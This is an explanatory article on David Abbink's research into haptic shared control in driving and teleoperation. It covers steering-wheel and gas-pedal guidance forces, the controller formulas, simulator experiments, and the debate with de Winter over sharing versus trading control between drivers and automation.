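# David Abbink's research on haptic shared control in driving and teleoperation

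## Why Abbink wants people and automation to share one control

In haptic shared control, a person and an automatic controller operate one machine together, each pushing on the same steering wheel, pedal or joystick. "Haptic" means to do with touch. In a car with this system, a driver who drifts left of the lane centre feels the wheel turn gently to the right. The driver can let it turn, hold it still or turn it the other way, and the wheel's resulting position determines where the car goes. David Abbink, a professor at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, has developed and tested the idea since 2002, at first for cars and later also for remotely operated robots.

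The control interface is whatever the person holds or presses to control the machine, such as a steering wheel, pedal, joystick or hand-held device. A force is a push or pull on that interface; on a steering wheel it takes the form of a torque, or turning force. The guidance force is the part that the automation adds through a motor. Stiffness is how much force it takes to move the interface a given distance from its resting position, where it would otherwise settle. For an ordinary spring, F = K·x, where F is the force, K the stiffness and x the distance from rest, so doubling K doubles the force needed to hold a wheel ten degrees from rest. A computer can use the motor to imitate springs of very different stiffness and to shift the resting position from moment to moment.

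Abbink's work on shared control began in spring 2002, when Nissan started a three-year project on a gas pedal whose force indicated how close the car ahead was. Nissan asked Delft's biomechanical engineers to join because the design depended on how the ankle and foot respond to force. Abbink measured and modelled those responses in his doctoral thesis, *Neuromuscular Analysis of Haptic Gas Pedal Feedback during Car Following* (2006). Mark Mulder, of Delft's aerospace faculty, and Erwin Boer, a researcher in San Diego, have worked with him on driving since 2002. Abbink said in a 2014 guest lecture, *Haptic Shared Control*, that Nissan put the pedal on sale in Japan and the United States in 2008 as "Distance Control Assist". His TU Delft staff page, *Dr.ir. D.A. (David) Abbink*, lists Nissan funding from 2002 to 2015 and Boeing funding from 2007 to 2011. His research expanded to remote robots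 with H-Haptics, a Delft-led programme that started in 2011 with 4.78 million euros of Dutch research money and 1.22 million from partners, according to NWO-I's *Research programme on human-machine interaction launched* (2011). One of its aims was remote maintenance of the fusion reactor ITER. He then held a personal grant for "Symbiotic Driving" from 2016 to 2021. TU Delft's *David Abbink receives Stevin Prize* (2024) lists him as professor of human-robot interaction in both the mechanical engineering and the industrial design faculties.

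### The trouble with standing by

In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) worry about automation that works most of the time, in surroundings nobody can fully predict, while a person stands by for the times it doesn't. They accept full automation for washing machines and assembly lines, which run in predictable surroundings and whose failures rarely endanger anyone.

Abbink's thesis discusses adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set separation from the car ahead and brakes by itself, but only up to a limit. If harder braking is needed, it sounds an alert for the driver to take over. The driver, who until then has not had to use the pedals and has had little reason to watch the gap, must now judge it and brake hard.

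Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have described for decades, mostly from aviation, how people who only supervise a machine lose track of what is going on around them and become less skilled at the task. They also misjudge how far to trust the automation, so some rely on it for things it cannot do and others switch it off where it would have helped. Abbink and colleagues, citing the human-factors researcher John Lee, add that these failures reinforce each other. Pilots who have relied on an imperfect autopilot make errors because they are out of practice. Regulators respond by handing more of the flying to the autopilot, and the pilots then get even less practice.

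One possible solution is to give only warnings, which leave the driver in control of the pedals, but Abbink's thesis cites problems with reliability, false alarms and nuisance. The other is to improve the automation until it no longer needs a person. Abbink describes this as the engineer's automatic reaction in TU Delft's *Robot and humans have to understand each other*, and says he would rather design the interaction so that person and machine strengthen each other.

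In the lecture, Abbink raises an objection to shared control under the name of Roseborough's dilemma. If the guidance is entirely correct, why keep a human at all? The objection has some force, because haptic guidance needs a computed "best" steering angle, and Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that the same angle could drive the car directly. Sharing control therefore requires at least as much automation as replacing the driver would. Abbink replies that the guidance will not be entirely correct. When people blame accidents on "human error", he asks whether they mean the operator or the designer. His reply holds only as long as designers fail to foresee things, but that seemed a safe assumption for cars on public roads when he gave the lecture.

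### Sharing and trading

The terms for the alternatives come from undersea robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) considered how a person on the surface and a computer might jointly run a remote vehicle with mechanical arms. They called control shared when "both human and computer are active at the same time" and traded when the two are active at different times. In their account, a computer that shares control relieves the person of some effort or extends what the person can do, while one that trades control either replaces the person or serves as a backup.

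Adaptive cruise control trades control of the pedals back and forth between the car and the driver. An autopilot that a pilot switches on and off works the same way. Engineers like this arrangement because on/off switches are easy to build, and it has spread widely. Its weak point is the handover, when a person who has been disengaged from the task has to resume it, sometimes quickly.

Haptic shared control removes the handover by keeping both the human and the automation on the control interface throughout. Abbink and Mulder defined it in a 2010 book chapter, *Neuromuscular Analysis as a Guideline in designing Shared Control*, and Abbink has used that definition since. It requires that both the human and the support system can exert forces on a control interface, and that the interface's position "remains the direct input to the controlled system". Because both forces act on the same object,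 the driver feels what the automation is contributing. Because the wheel's position alone steers the car, a given wheel angle always produces the same tyre angle, whether the driver, the automation or both turned the wheel.

Abbink and colleagues think the first instance of haptic shared control may well be the "virtual fixtures" of Louis Rosenberg, then a graduate student at Stanford. In *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance*, Rosenberg (1993) compares them to a ruler, which makes it quicker to draw a straight line and removes most of the need to look. A computer can create the feel of a ruler by applying forces to the handle of a remote-controlled robot. The fixture can be a rigid or springy surface, or a field that attracts or repels the hand. Rosenberg had six people put pegs into holes using a robot arm. Without fixtures, a transmission delay of 450 milliseconds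 cut their performance by 44%; with the best fixtures, he measured no loss.

Another early source is *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, a NASA report by Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003), which gave many people in the field their picture of shared control as a horse and rider. Flemisch and colleagues describe a cyclist in a crowded park who has to stop to read a map. A rider on horseback could read it while moving, because the horse avoids trees by itself and the rider can feel what it is doing through the seat and the reins. The tighter the rein, the more of the path the rider chooses. Later work at NASA turned this into two fixed settings in a flight simulator, with a stiffer stick for the loose rein and a softer one for the tight. Abbink wanted a continuous range between them. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has drawbacks,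 since riding takes a good deal of training and horses need watching even on routine outings.

### Four guidelines, and what a force can do about them

Abbink and colleagues summarize the human-factors literature in four guidelines for any system in which people work with automation, and argue that forces on the interface can meet all four.

The guideline is that the person should always remain in control and be able to feel or start smooth shifts in how much the automation does. Under traded control, the shift is all or nothing. Haptic shared control makes it gradual by varying the stiffness of the guidance on the wheel. With no guidance, the driver steers manually. At a very high stiffness, the wheel holds the computed angle whatever the driver does, which amounts to full automation. The designer can pick any setting in between or let the setting change on the road. Abbink and colleagues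 call this setting the level of haptic authority. At the highest levels nobody can overrule the wheel, which conflicts with keeping the person in control. They therefore propose limiting the guidance force to what a person can produce, so that the driver can always overrule it. However, a limit that suits a strong driver with both hands on the wheel may be too high for a frail one.

Under the guidelines, people should also get continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits lie. Drivers get this feedback through the force on the wheel. Whenever the wheel is away from the computed angle, the driver feels a push towards that angle, and a harder push means a larger difference or a stiffer setting. The force shows what the automation is doing better than it shows the automation's limits. If the driver feels no push, the wheel may be exactly at the computed angle or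 the system may have failed, and the driver has to move the wheel to find out which.

The next requirement is continuous interaction, which designers tend to avoid because constant messages annoy people or add to their work. Abbink argues that a force is less of a nuisance because the body can deal with much of it without deliberate thought. A driver can stay relaxed and let the wheel move, tense the muscles to resist it, or actively give way. Each response changes the wheel's position, and the motor changes its force in turn. Muscle reflexes handle part of this exchange, and they are faster than visual feedback, which Abbink says in his lecture has a delay of more than 200 milliseconds.

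Lastly, the person should perform better or work less hard. The mechanics don't guarantee this, so Abbink and colleagues support the claim with experiments, most of which compare shared control with unaided driving, not full automation. They expect that a person who feels the automation's actions will maintain skills and catch errors more easily than one who gets only alerts, but they say this "has not been proven yet".

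### Mixing inputs behind the driver's back

A person and a computer can also act at the same time without both acting on the same control. In input-mixing shared control, a computer blends the driver's steering angle with its own and sends the result to the tyres. Abbink and Mulder give the example of a lane-keeping system built on steer-by-wire, where electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the tyres. The computer adds steering only when the driver steers out of the lane, and it adds enough to keep the car in.

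They object that the driver cannot overrule such a system and may not notice that it is active, especially if the wheel gives no force. Whether the driver can overrule it must depend on how much steering the computer may add. If the limit is small enough, the driver could out-steer the computer, but would not feel where the limit lay. They also object that the same wheel angle now produces different tyre angles at different times, which is true at any limit, and they cite earlier research that found a constant relation important for steering.

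In Abbink's view, adding forces does not solve the scheme's problems. A Delft design for aircraft, the haptic flight director, let the pilot feel the autopilot's actions through the stick. With the stick centred, the aircraft received the autopilot's input in full, and the pilot added to it by moving the stick off centre. The pilot felt the autopilot's actions as disturbances and had to resist them to keep the stick still. With guidance forces, by contrast, yielding to the push helps to carry out the automation's plan. Abbink and colleagues argue that a pilot who has to fight the signal will find it hard to tell when and how to disagree with the automation. They add that an aircraft whose response keeps changing will spoil the pilot's sense of how it flies, which the pilot would need if the automation failed. They base these arguments on how people learn to control things, and acknowledge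 that, as of 2011, nobody had tested the long-term effects.

### A wider definition, and when to use it

By 2018, the term "shared control" was used for surgical robots, wheelchairs steered by brain signals and much else, often without a definition. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) proposed one for all these uses. They defined shared control as humans and robots interacting "congruently in a perception-action cycle" to perform a changing task that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. A perception-action cycle is the loop of sensing a situation, acting on it and sensing the result. "Congruently" means, roughly, that the human and the robot are in the loop at the same time.

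Forces are no longer essential. A wheelchair user and an intelligent wheelchair can share the decision to turn at the next corner, and input-mixing counts as well. The definition still shuts out a good deal:

- traded control, because the two parties take turns;
- warnings and decision aids, which help a person to perceive but do not act;
- stability control that corrects a skid faster than any human could, because the person could not do that job alone.

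The last of these is slightly at odds with the fact that the paper also includes exoskeletons and other robots that help people exceed their physical limits.

The paper's first design axiom is that each party should perceive directly how the other is shaping its intention, without having to wait and see what the machine does. A driver whose steer-by-wire system adds steering without force feedback learns of it only from the movement of the car. Such input-mixing meets the paper's definition of shared control, but it is poor shared control by this axiom. A corollary is that designers should keep conflicts rare by modelling the robot's actions on human behaviour, and make sure the person has the time and ability to influence the outcome when a conflict does occur.

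The second axiom concerns when people and robots should share control. Abbink and colleagues expect sharing to improve safety most when conditions can quickly move outside what the designers anticipated and the person must immediately become more involved. They expect it to improve performance most when the person's own control, perception or thinking is the bottleneck and the robot is good at what the person lacks. They call these axioms, but they present the underlying claim as a hypothesis, namely that sharing keeps people aware of what a robot is doing as it nears its limits.

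They also say that traded control may be the better choice if the handover leaves the person enough time to get back into the task and the system can identify every situation that needs a human, accurately and early. The person can then safely attend to something else, which is most of what people want from automation and which a shared steering wheel does not allow. The case for sharing therefore depends on the limits of machines as much as on those of people. A car that could reliably warn its driver a minute before reaching its limits would remove much of the reason for keeping the driver's hands on the wheel.

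## How the guiding forces are computed and how strong they should be

Many times a second, a haptic shared controller turns sensor data about the road and the car into a preferred steering angle, then turns that angle into a torque on the wheel. Abbink and colleagues describe these as two separate mappings, and either can go wrong on its own. A controller with a sensible angle may push too weakly to help or too strongly for the driver to override. A well-chosen torque doesn't help if it steers the car along a path the driver doesn't want.

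### From the road to a torque

The lane-keeping system that Abbink's group built in 2008 looks 0.7 seconds ahead. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, set out the calculation because they later used this system as a baseline. The computer predicts where the car will be in 0.7 seconds if the steering wheel stays where it is. At 24 metres per second, the speed in their simulator, that is about 17 metres down the road. It then compares the predicted position and heading with those of the lane centre at that point. The sideways difference is the lateral error, and the torque follows from both differences:

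torque = Kf · (D · lateral error + P · heading error)

D and P set how much each error counts, and Kf scales the total. Because the errors are predicted, the driver feels a push into a bend before the car has drifted wide. Abbink and colleagues found that looking ahead also made the system cut corners a little, as human drivers do.

This torque turns the wheel towards the preferred angle but does little to hold it there, so Abbink's group added a virtual spring around that angle. They made its stiffness, the level of haptic authority, rise with criticality, the urgency of the situation. In the early versions, the stiffness grew with the lateral error, so the guidance became firmer near the lane edges.

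*Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, 2018), a master's thesis that Abbink supervised, gives a complete formula for a later version. The formula measures criticality by the time left before the car crosses a lane boundary. When more than two seconds remain, the spring has only the wheel's ordinary stiffness. Below two seconds, the stiffness rises smoothly to about 1.6 times the ordinary value at one second and three times at the boundary. It rises no further, so that a driver can still leave the lane on purpose. Zwaan chose two seconds because drivers on a straight road typically correct their course with about 1.3 seconds left. The maximum is three times the ordinary value because people in a pilot study said they disliked higher settings.

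### Two springs on one wheel

A simplified example shows how such a spring and a driver's arms settle on an angle. The numbers are invented for illustration, do not come from Abbink's papers, and ignore every other force on the wheel, such as friction and the pull of the tyres. Suppose the driver's arms act as a spring of stiffness Kh around the angle the driver wants, xdes, and the controller acts as a spring of stiffness Ks around its preferred angle, xopt. The wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

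Kh · (xdes − angle) = Ks · (angle − xopt)

angle = (Kh · xdes + Ks · xopt) / (Kh + Ks)

Suppose the driver wants a steering angle of 10 degrees and the controller prefers 4, with the driver's stiffness Kh at 0.2 Nm per degree and the controller's stiffness Ks at 0.1. The wheel settles at 8 degrees, and each side pushes against the other with 0.4 Nm. If Ks rises to 0.4, the wheel moves to 6 degrees and each side pushes with 0.8 Nm. The driver can return the wheel to 8 degrees by tensing up until Kh reaches 0.8, but the opposing torques then grow to 1.6 Nm, four times their original value at the same steering angle. Zwaan saw this pattern in a simulation with a virtual driver: when the driver stiffened to match the controller, the path returned to the original and the torques increased.

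In this formula, the angle equals xdes when Ks is zero, which amounts to manual steering, and approaches xopt as Ks grows without limit, which amounts to automation. If xdes and xopt are equal, the torques vanish at any stiffness, so a high level of haptic authority requires no extra effort from the driver until the two angles differ.

### Why Abbink measures muscles first

The driver's stiffness in this example changes from moment to moment, as people relax, resist or give way. They stiffen an arm by co-contraction, tensing muscles that pull in opposite directions. *Influence of steering wheel stiffness and road width on drivers' neuromuscular stiffness* notes that drivers stiffen their arms on narrow roads and adapt to the feel of the wheel. A designer needs to know how widely a driver's stiffness varies to predict how a given torque will affect the car.

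Abbink began his doctoral work on the gas pedal by studying the driver's foot. He measured how well people perceive pedal forces, including the effect of footwear, and how far the ankle and foot move in response to a force while the driver follows another car. When the haptic pedal was on, drivers let it move their foot when it pushed, as people do when told to keep a force constant. Abbink traced much of this yielding to a reflex from the Golgi tendon organs, sensors in the tendons that respond to muscle force. Part of the control therefore ran through the spinal cord, without first involving the brain.

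Even so, tuning has mostly remained trial and error. Abbink and colleagues complained in 2011 that researchers who used a fixed stiffness in user studies never explained how they had chosen it. In 2018, Abbink and colleagues wrote that measured muscle behaviour could provide a formal basis for the choice. Yet that year both Scholtens and Zwaan, working with Abbink, still set most of their controller's gains by hand.

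### The gas pedal

How hard the Nissan pedal should push depends on what counts as too close to the car ahead. *Study on Driver's Car Following Abilities Based on an Active Haptic Support* (Kuge, Yamamura and colleagues, 2006) describes a related prototype that computed the push from two quantities. Time headway is the distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed, and time to collision is how long the two cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. A driver at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car doing 20, has a headway of two seconds and a time to collision of ten. Both matter, because a tailgater who matches the other car's speed has a short headway but is not closing in. The Delft pedal also became stiffer as the car ahead came nearer.

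A stiff enough spring can turn a steering wheel into an autopilot, because it can pull the wheel in either direction toward any angle the computer sets. Stiffening this pedal can't do the same, because its spring only pushes up against the foot, and accelerating means pressing down. If the spring becomes too stiff for the driver to overcome, Abbink and colleagues point out, there is "no control possible at all".

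In Abbink's experiments, drivers used less physical effort with the pedal and followed the car ahead at least as well as without it. The force could also replace vision for short periods. De Winter, Mulder and van Paassen describe the earlier results as equal precision with less movement of the accelerator. This reduction in control activity does not by itself show that drivers had less to think about. In the field test by Kuge and colleagues, drivers who naturally follow closely reported a lower workload and kept a longer, steadier gap. However, the prototype also slowed the car automatically, so these results cannot be attributed to the pedal alone. *Haptic feedback of front car motion can improve driving control* (2024), from outside Abbink's group, reports that a virtual elastic link to the car in front helped 15 people drive more smoothly and stay closer to the road in a simulation.

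In the most direct comparison with traded control, drivers tried the haptic pedal, adaptive cruise control and ordinary driving in dense traffic on the expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. They had to switch the cruise control back on each time the traffic fell below a minimum speed, and brake themselves whenever the car needed to slow at more than 2.5 metres per second squared. They preferred the pedal to both alternatives, mainly because the repeated switching annoyed them. Abbink and colleagues describe the comparison in a single paragraph of their 2018 paper and give neither the number of drivers nor any measure of safety. The result also depends on the cruise control available at the time, because a system that kept working down to a standstill would remove most of what the drivers disliked.

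Nissan combined the pedal it sold with automatic braking. It announced the system in March 2006, in a press release published by The Auto Channel as *NISSAN DEVELOPS DISTANCE CONTROL ASSIST SYSTEM* (2006), and the NZ Herald later reported that the system would go on sale in Japan in the new Fuga. Nissan's product page, *Intelligent Distance Control*, lists a pedal that pushes back as a feature of some models. The car brakes by itself when the driver's foot is off the accelerator, and if the driver presses the accelerator while the car is braking, a motor pushes the pedal up. The braking bypasses the pedal, so the product mixes haptic shared control with conventional automation. The page does not mention Delft, and the link between the product and the research comes from Abbink's own account.

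### When driver and controller disagree

Researchers usually count a conflict whenever the driver and the controller apply torque in opposite directions, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean serious disagreement. In Zwaan's experiment, drivers were in conflict for 68% of their time on straight sections because any small correction away from the exact centre of the road qualified.

Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, tested a controller that lacked information the driver had. Eleven people steered a simulated car along the centreline of a road at 15 miles per hour. The controller aimed for a point on the centreline 10 metres ahead but could not sense the thirty obstacles on that line. Griffiths and Gillespie explain that choosing the stiffness is a compromise, because a stiff spring resists wind gusts and sloping roads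 better but may be hard for a driver to overpower. They used a weak spring, at 1.2 Nm per radian, and capped its torque at 0.82 Nm, which it reached only when the wheel was about 39 degrees from the controller's preferred angle.

Between obstacles, the guidance reduced the drivers' error by 30%. But they hit 2.8% of the obstacles with guidance and 0.57% without it, or roughly nine collisions compared with two. When the screen was blank except for one-second glimpses on request, guidance raised the collision rate from 1.8% to 6.4%. In a third run, where drivers also did a listening task, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Griffiths and Gillespie note that the guidance always steered towards the obstacles, which makes this a harsh test. A car with good sensors would detect most obstacles, but the same problem would return with any it missed.

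One remedy is to keep the wheel soft until stiffness is needed. Zwaan tested this with 14 people in a simulator, comparing the adaptive spring with fixed soft and fixed stiff ones. The adaptive spring produced lower opposing torques than the stiff one. In wide curves, drivers were in conflict with the stiff spring 30% of the time, against 11% with the others. Safety margins hardly differed between the controllers, so the experiment did not show that a stiffer wheel is safer. Zwaan suspects that the margins were similar because the controller's path cut corners more sharply than the drivers did.

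The variable that controls the stiffness also matters. According to Zwaan, Abbink and Mulder tried increasing the stiffness with distance from the reference trajectory in 2009, and this enlarged the conflicts. This makes sense because the wheel then becomes stiffer when a driver deliberately takes another line.

Changing lanes is one such disagreement, because a lane-keeping system is designed to resist it. Tsoi (2010), working with Mark Mulder and Abbink, let the controller switch its reference trajectory to the other lane, depending on the surroundings and how hard the driver pushes. To the driver, this feels like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the turn indicator makes the hill less steep. The system could instead switch off when the driver indicates, but drivers forget to indicate, and they would then have no support after the lane change until they switched the system on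 again. In an experiment with Tsoi's controller, the benefits of lane keeping remained and drivers changed lanes comfortably, though the forces were still occasionally higher.

An obstacle that appears suddenly leaves less time, and the controller may not know which side is better to pass on. Abbink and colleagues would leave that choice to the driver, and add that car makers may not want to be responsible for choosing between a pedestrian and a ditch. *Reducing Steering Wheel Stiffness is beneficial in Supporting Evasive Maneuvers* (della Penna, van Paassen and colleagues, 2010) proposes lowering the stiffness around the angle that leads straight into the object, so that the wheel turns away from it more easily. In very urgent cases the stiffness becomes negative. If the wheel moves away from that angle, the motor pushes it further in the same direction, so the driver has to tense up to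 keep heading for the object. Once the driver picks a side, the guidance helps to complete the turn without overshooting.

Drivers in a simulator crashed less often with this system than without any guidance, used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner, which is a large improvement compared with the delay in visual feedback. The benefit depends on sensors detecting the object. It is unclear how much choice the driver keeps in the most urgent cases. A wheel with negative stiffness amplifies any small hand movement, including one the driver didn't intend.

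### Separating the path from the push

Many conflicts on an ordinary road have a simpler cause, which is that the driver and the controller take the same bend differently. The 2008 controller made this hard to fix because its path and its forces came out of one calculation. A designer who adjusted the feedback to suit a driver's line also changed how hard the system pushed. The proposal of van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2017), in *Four design choices for haptic shared control*, was to give the designer four separate settings:

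- the *human-compatible reference*, a trajectory resembling one a person would drive;
- the *strength of haptic feedback*, which sets how hard the system corrects departures from that trajectory;
- the *level of haptic support*, which sets how much of the steering needed for the bend the system supplies in advance, even when the car is exactly on the trajectory;
- the *level of haptic authority*, the stiffness around the preferred angle.

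Scholtens and colleagues built the first working version and tested it with 16 drivers in a simulator, on ten bends with a radius of 300 metres. Their reference was the drivers' own average path from an earlier day. Conflicts fell by a factor of 2.3 and the driver's torque by a factor of 3.2 compared with the 2008 controller. They kept the level of haptic authority at the wheel's normal stiffness, so the result applies only to the other three settings. Because the feedback torques were similar in size in both controllers, they attributed the improvements to the steering supplied in advance and to a reference that suited the way drivers enter a bend.

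Matching human driving more closely did not always reduce conflicts. The reference path was within 4 centimetres of the drivers' average path in right-hand bends and within 17 centimetres in left-hand bends, yet conflicts were rarer in the left-hand bends. Scholtens and colleagues suggest that the error in left-hand bends happened to be towards the inside, where drivers wanted to go anyway.

The drivers' ratings of the new controller were not significantly better, and the fall in their torque is ambiguous. A bend requires a certain amount of steering torque, so when the system supplies more, the driver supplies less. Scholtens and colleagues interpreted the lower driver torque as acceptance, but a driver who had stopped contributing would also show little torque and few conflicts.

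Huijsing (2022), in *Effects and acceptance of haptic shared control design choices for car steering*, varied the level of haptic support and found that conflict was 70% lower at the highest setting than at the lowest. At the highest setting, drivers used 81% less steering effort than in manual driving. They also rated the support better as it increased. Zwaan observes that at full support the car will follow the reference by itself if nothing disturbs it, and went no higher than 80% to keep drivers engaged. People seem to like the guidance best when it leaves them least to do, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping them practised and alert.

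Fitting the path to each driver can also reduce disagreement, without requiring the driver to do less. *Reducing conflicts in Haptic Shared Control during curve negotiation* (Scholtens, 2018), the master's thesis behind the 16-driver experiment, compared a path fitted to the average driver with one fitted to each individual. Both reduced conflicts. Drivers rated the individual version only marginally higher than the average one for usefulness and satisfaction, but it was the only one they rated above both the 2008 controller and manual driving. Most of the reduction in conflict therefore came from the new structure, and individual fitting made drivers like it slightly more.

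Abbink and colleagues proposed in 2011 that controllers should learn the preferences of individual drivers, and added in 2018 that controllers may need to keep adapting as the driver does. Scholtens fitted each path once, from a drive a week or more earlier, and then left it fixed. A controller that learned from corrections on the road would need some way to tell a driver's preference from a mistake, or from a swerve around something its sensors had missed, because each can produce the same torque on the wheel.

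## What driving experiments show, and the dispute over handing control back and forth

The main result for steering comes from an experiment that Mark Mulder, Abbink and Boer published in 2012. Forty-two people of varying age and driving experience steered through bends in a fixed-base simulator, whose cabin stays still. With haptic shared control, they reversed the wheel 16% less often than when steering alone, the wheel angle varied 15% less, and the car's largest sideways error fell by 11%. The researchers also tested full automation by running the controller with no hands on the wheel, which cut the largest error by 35% but reduced the person's role to watching.

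In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink wrote up a debate they had been holding in front of students for about ten years. Abbink cites the 2012 experiment as evidence that driver and automation together steer better than either does alone. This seems to contradict the 35% figure, but the researchers had tried three hands-off tunings of the controller. Gentle guidance alone kept the car on the road but held the lane rather poorly, and a driver holding the wheel improved on it. De Winter points out that guidance too strong for a driver to override did better than human drivers. Abbink's claim therefore holds when shared control is compared with weak tunings, but not with the strongest.

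The reductions of 16% and 15% are in how much drivers moved the wheel and don't measure mental effort. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) measured both. Their 24 drivers steered a simulated car 1.8 metres wide down a 2.2-metre lane between rows of cones, with guidance from the 2008 controller. Steering reversals fell from 0.73 to 0.51 per second, and drivers' ratings of their own workload on a standard questionnaire fell from 48% to 33% of the scale. The torque they applied to the wheel hardly changed, so the guidance reduced mental effort more than physical effort.

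### Faster with guidance

Most earlier experiments had fixed the car's speed. Melman and colleagues let drivers choose it, and they drove faster with guidance, averaging 113.3 km/h against 105.7 without it. They also spent 24% of the time above 125 km/h, up from 10%. They still spent half as much time outside the cones and were further in time from crossing a lane edge, so the higher speed cancelled only part of the benefit of guidance. But the road had no traffic or unexpected events, conditions in which extra speed is least harmful. The course ended in a sharp bend that a car could take at no more than about 125 km/h. The two largest errors there both came from drivers with guidance, one of whom arrived at 135 km/h, although average errors did not differ significantly.

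Melman and colleagues remedied the speeding by fading the guidance out between 125 and 130 km/h. Average speed returned to 106.4 km/h, and drivers kept to the lane just as well. Fourteen of the 24 drivers never went fast enough to feel the guidance fade, but they had learned in practice runs that it would, and that was apparently enough to keep their speed down. De Winter answers in the debate that a speed limiter would make speeding impossible.

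### When the guidance fails

In all these runs the guidance worked as its designers intended. By 2018, Abbink saw this as a weakness of the whole field, including his own work. He and his colleagues wrote that many researchers believed sharing control could reduce the known problems of trading it, but that solid evidence was lacking. They blamed a "rather self-confirming approach", in which researchers tested each system only on the task they had built it for. Under their third design axiom, researchers should therefore also test a system beyond those limits, wherever people might realistically use it. They added that a fair comparison of designs must include conditions that let the person and the machine each show what they can do independently.

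Abbink had already run one such test with Mulder. In *Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers* (Mulder and Abbink, 2011), drivers in a simulator had to swerve around obstacles that were 1.4 seconds away. Unaided drivers hit 21.2% of the obstacles, and drivers with guidance hit 15.2%. When the guidance failed, the figure rose to 64.7%. Mulder and Abbink compare this with the 100% that a fully automatic car would hit if it failed in the same way, but it is also three times the rate for unaided drivers. At these rates, guidance would cause more collisions than it prevented if it failed in more than about 12% of such emergencies.

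Drivers can also keep steering against guidance after it switches off. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should drivers be operating within an automation-free bandwidth?*, compared continuous guidance with guidance that came on only when the car strayed from the lane centre. When the guidance cut out before a curve, some of their 32 drivers made dangerous steering oscillations. The second design reduced this problem, presumably because drivers were still doing most of the steering. But it also reduces their workload less. When Melman and colleagues tried a similar design, drivers rated their workload at 42%, which was not significantly below manual driving.

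Abbink prefers to cite a 2008 experiment by Frank Flemisch and others, in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. All the drivers who had been letting the car drive itself went off the road, while those sharing control stayed in their lane. De Winter objects that this outcome requires a driver who misunderstands the system and a total loss of sensing at the worst possible moment. He argues that such cases are rare and that investigators study each one so that engineers can remove the cause. That is a reasonable point about how often the failure happens, but a driver relying on the automation is still in danger when it fails this way.

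### A sum for a thousand emergencies

De Winter's case for trading control relies heavily on emergency steering. He cites a simulator experiment led by Akshay Bhardwaj of the University of Michigan, in which 48 drivers encountered a pedestrian and the car automatically steered around them. In one version, the computer disconnected the steering wheel from the car's front wheels. In the other two, the steering wheel stayed connected and the driver felt either strong or weak guidance. The experimenters also made the system fail, so that it either did nothing or steered into oncoming traffic. Strong guidance led to fewer collisions than weak guidance when the system worked and more when it failed.

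He then imagines 1,000 emergencies in which the automation steers correctly 99% of the time and into oncoming traffic the other 1%. Using the collision rates from the experiment, he expects 10 collisions with the driver disconnected, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The automation steers wrongly in only ten cases, so at least 218 of the 228 collisions happen when the car is steering correctly and the driver resists or fails to follow. According to de Winter, disconnecting the driver would be safer even if the automation failed in a quarter of all emergencies.

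The calculation assumes that the system acts only in real emergencies and that people on real roads would react as they did in the simulator. If the system also swerved for a shadow on an empty road, it would cause collisions that the calculation leaves out. The calculation also covers only one kind of trading, in which the computer briefly takes the wheel from a driver who is already steering. Abbink is more worried about the opposite handover, in which the automation disengages and a driver who has not been steering must take over.

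Abbink wants to exclude emergency braking and steering from the dispute. He argues that these systems act only at the last moment, typically with less than a second to go, so they do what no human could and drivers don't come to depend on them. De Winter accuses him of excluding a counterexample to protect his theory. However, the 2018 definition of shared control, which de Winter co-wrote, already ruled out tasks beyond human ability. But Abbink had tested shared control for swerves with 1.4 seconds to go, so he can hardly dismiss all evasive steering as irrelevant. According to the debate article, a car could have both haptic guidance for lane keeping and automatic steering for emergencies. Engineers would still have to work out how both systems should resolve conflicts with the driver, and whether such a forceful wheel movement could injure someone's hands or arms.

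### Sharing and trading side by side

Few researchers have directly compared sharing control with handing it back and forth. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) did so in *Who's the Boss?*, with 11 people driving a simulated course at a constant 10 metres per second. Each run had ten obstacles. Two were invisible to the driver and another two to the automation, so each had to avoid obstacles the other could not detect. Participants drove with haptic shared control, with an autopilot they switched on and off with a button, and with an "active safety" system that took over when it predicted a collision.

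| Arrangement | Obstacles both could see | Invisible to the driver | Invisible to the automation | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 hit | 3 of 66 hit | 2 of 66 hit | 1.8% hit |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 hit | 4 of 66 hit | 1 of 66 hit | 3.0% hit |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 hit | 19 of 66 hit | 0 of 66 hit | 6.7% hit |

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that sharing gave the best overall performance. It had the fewest collisions, but the overall difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant. The active safety system did badly with obstacles drivers could not see, because drivers often refused to let the wheel turn. Abbink's argument is mostly about obstacles the automation misses. Sharing had no advantage in avoiding collisions with these, since it had two and the autopilot had one. However, drivers using the autopilot swerved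 significantly wider around them, which suggests they reacted late.

The set-up may have made the autopilot look better than it is, because participants knew the automation would miss two obstacles in every 90-second run and so had little chance to become bored or complacent. As Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge, people probably handle a rare fault differently. The collisions in the first column are also a small problem for both sides of the debate, because neither the drivers nor the automation hit any of those obstacles when working alone.

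In *Highly Automated Driving*, a master's thesis that Abbink and Petermeijer supervised, Van Dintel (2019) used shared control to ease the handover from car to driver. Thirty people sat in a moving simulator and played Angry Birds while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. A beep and a flashing icon signalled them to take over five or seven seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle. Under traded control, they got full control back at once, while under shared control the steering wheel kept guiding them as they changed lanes.

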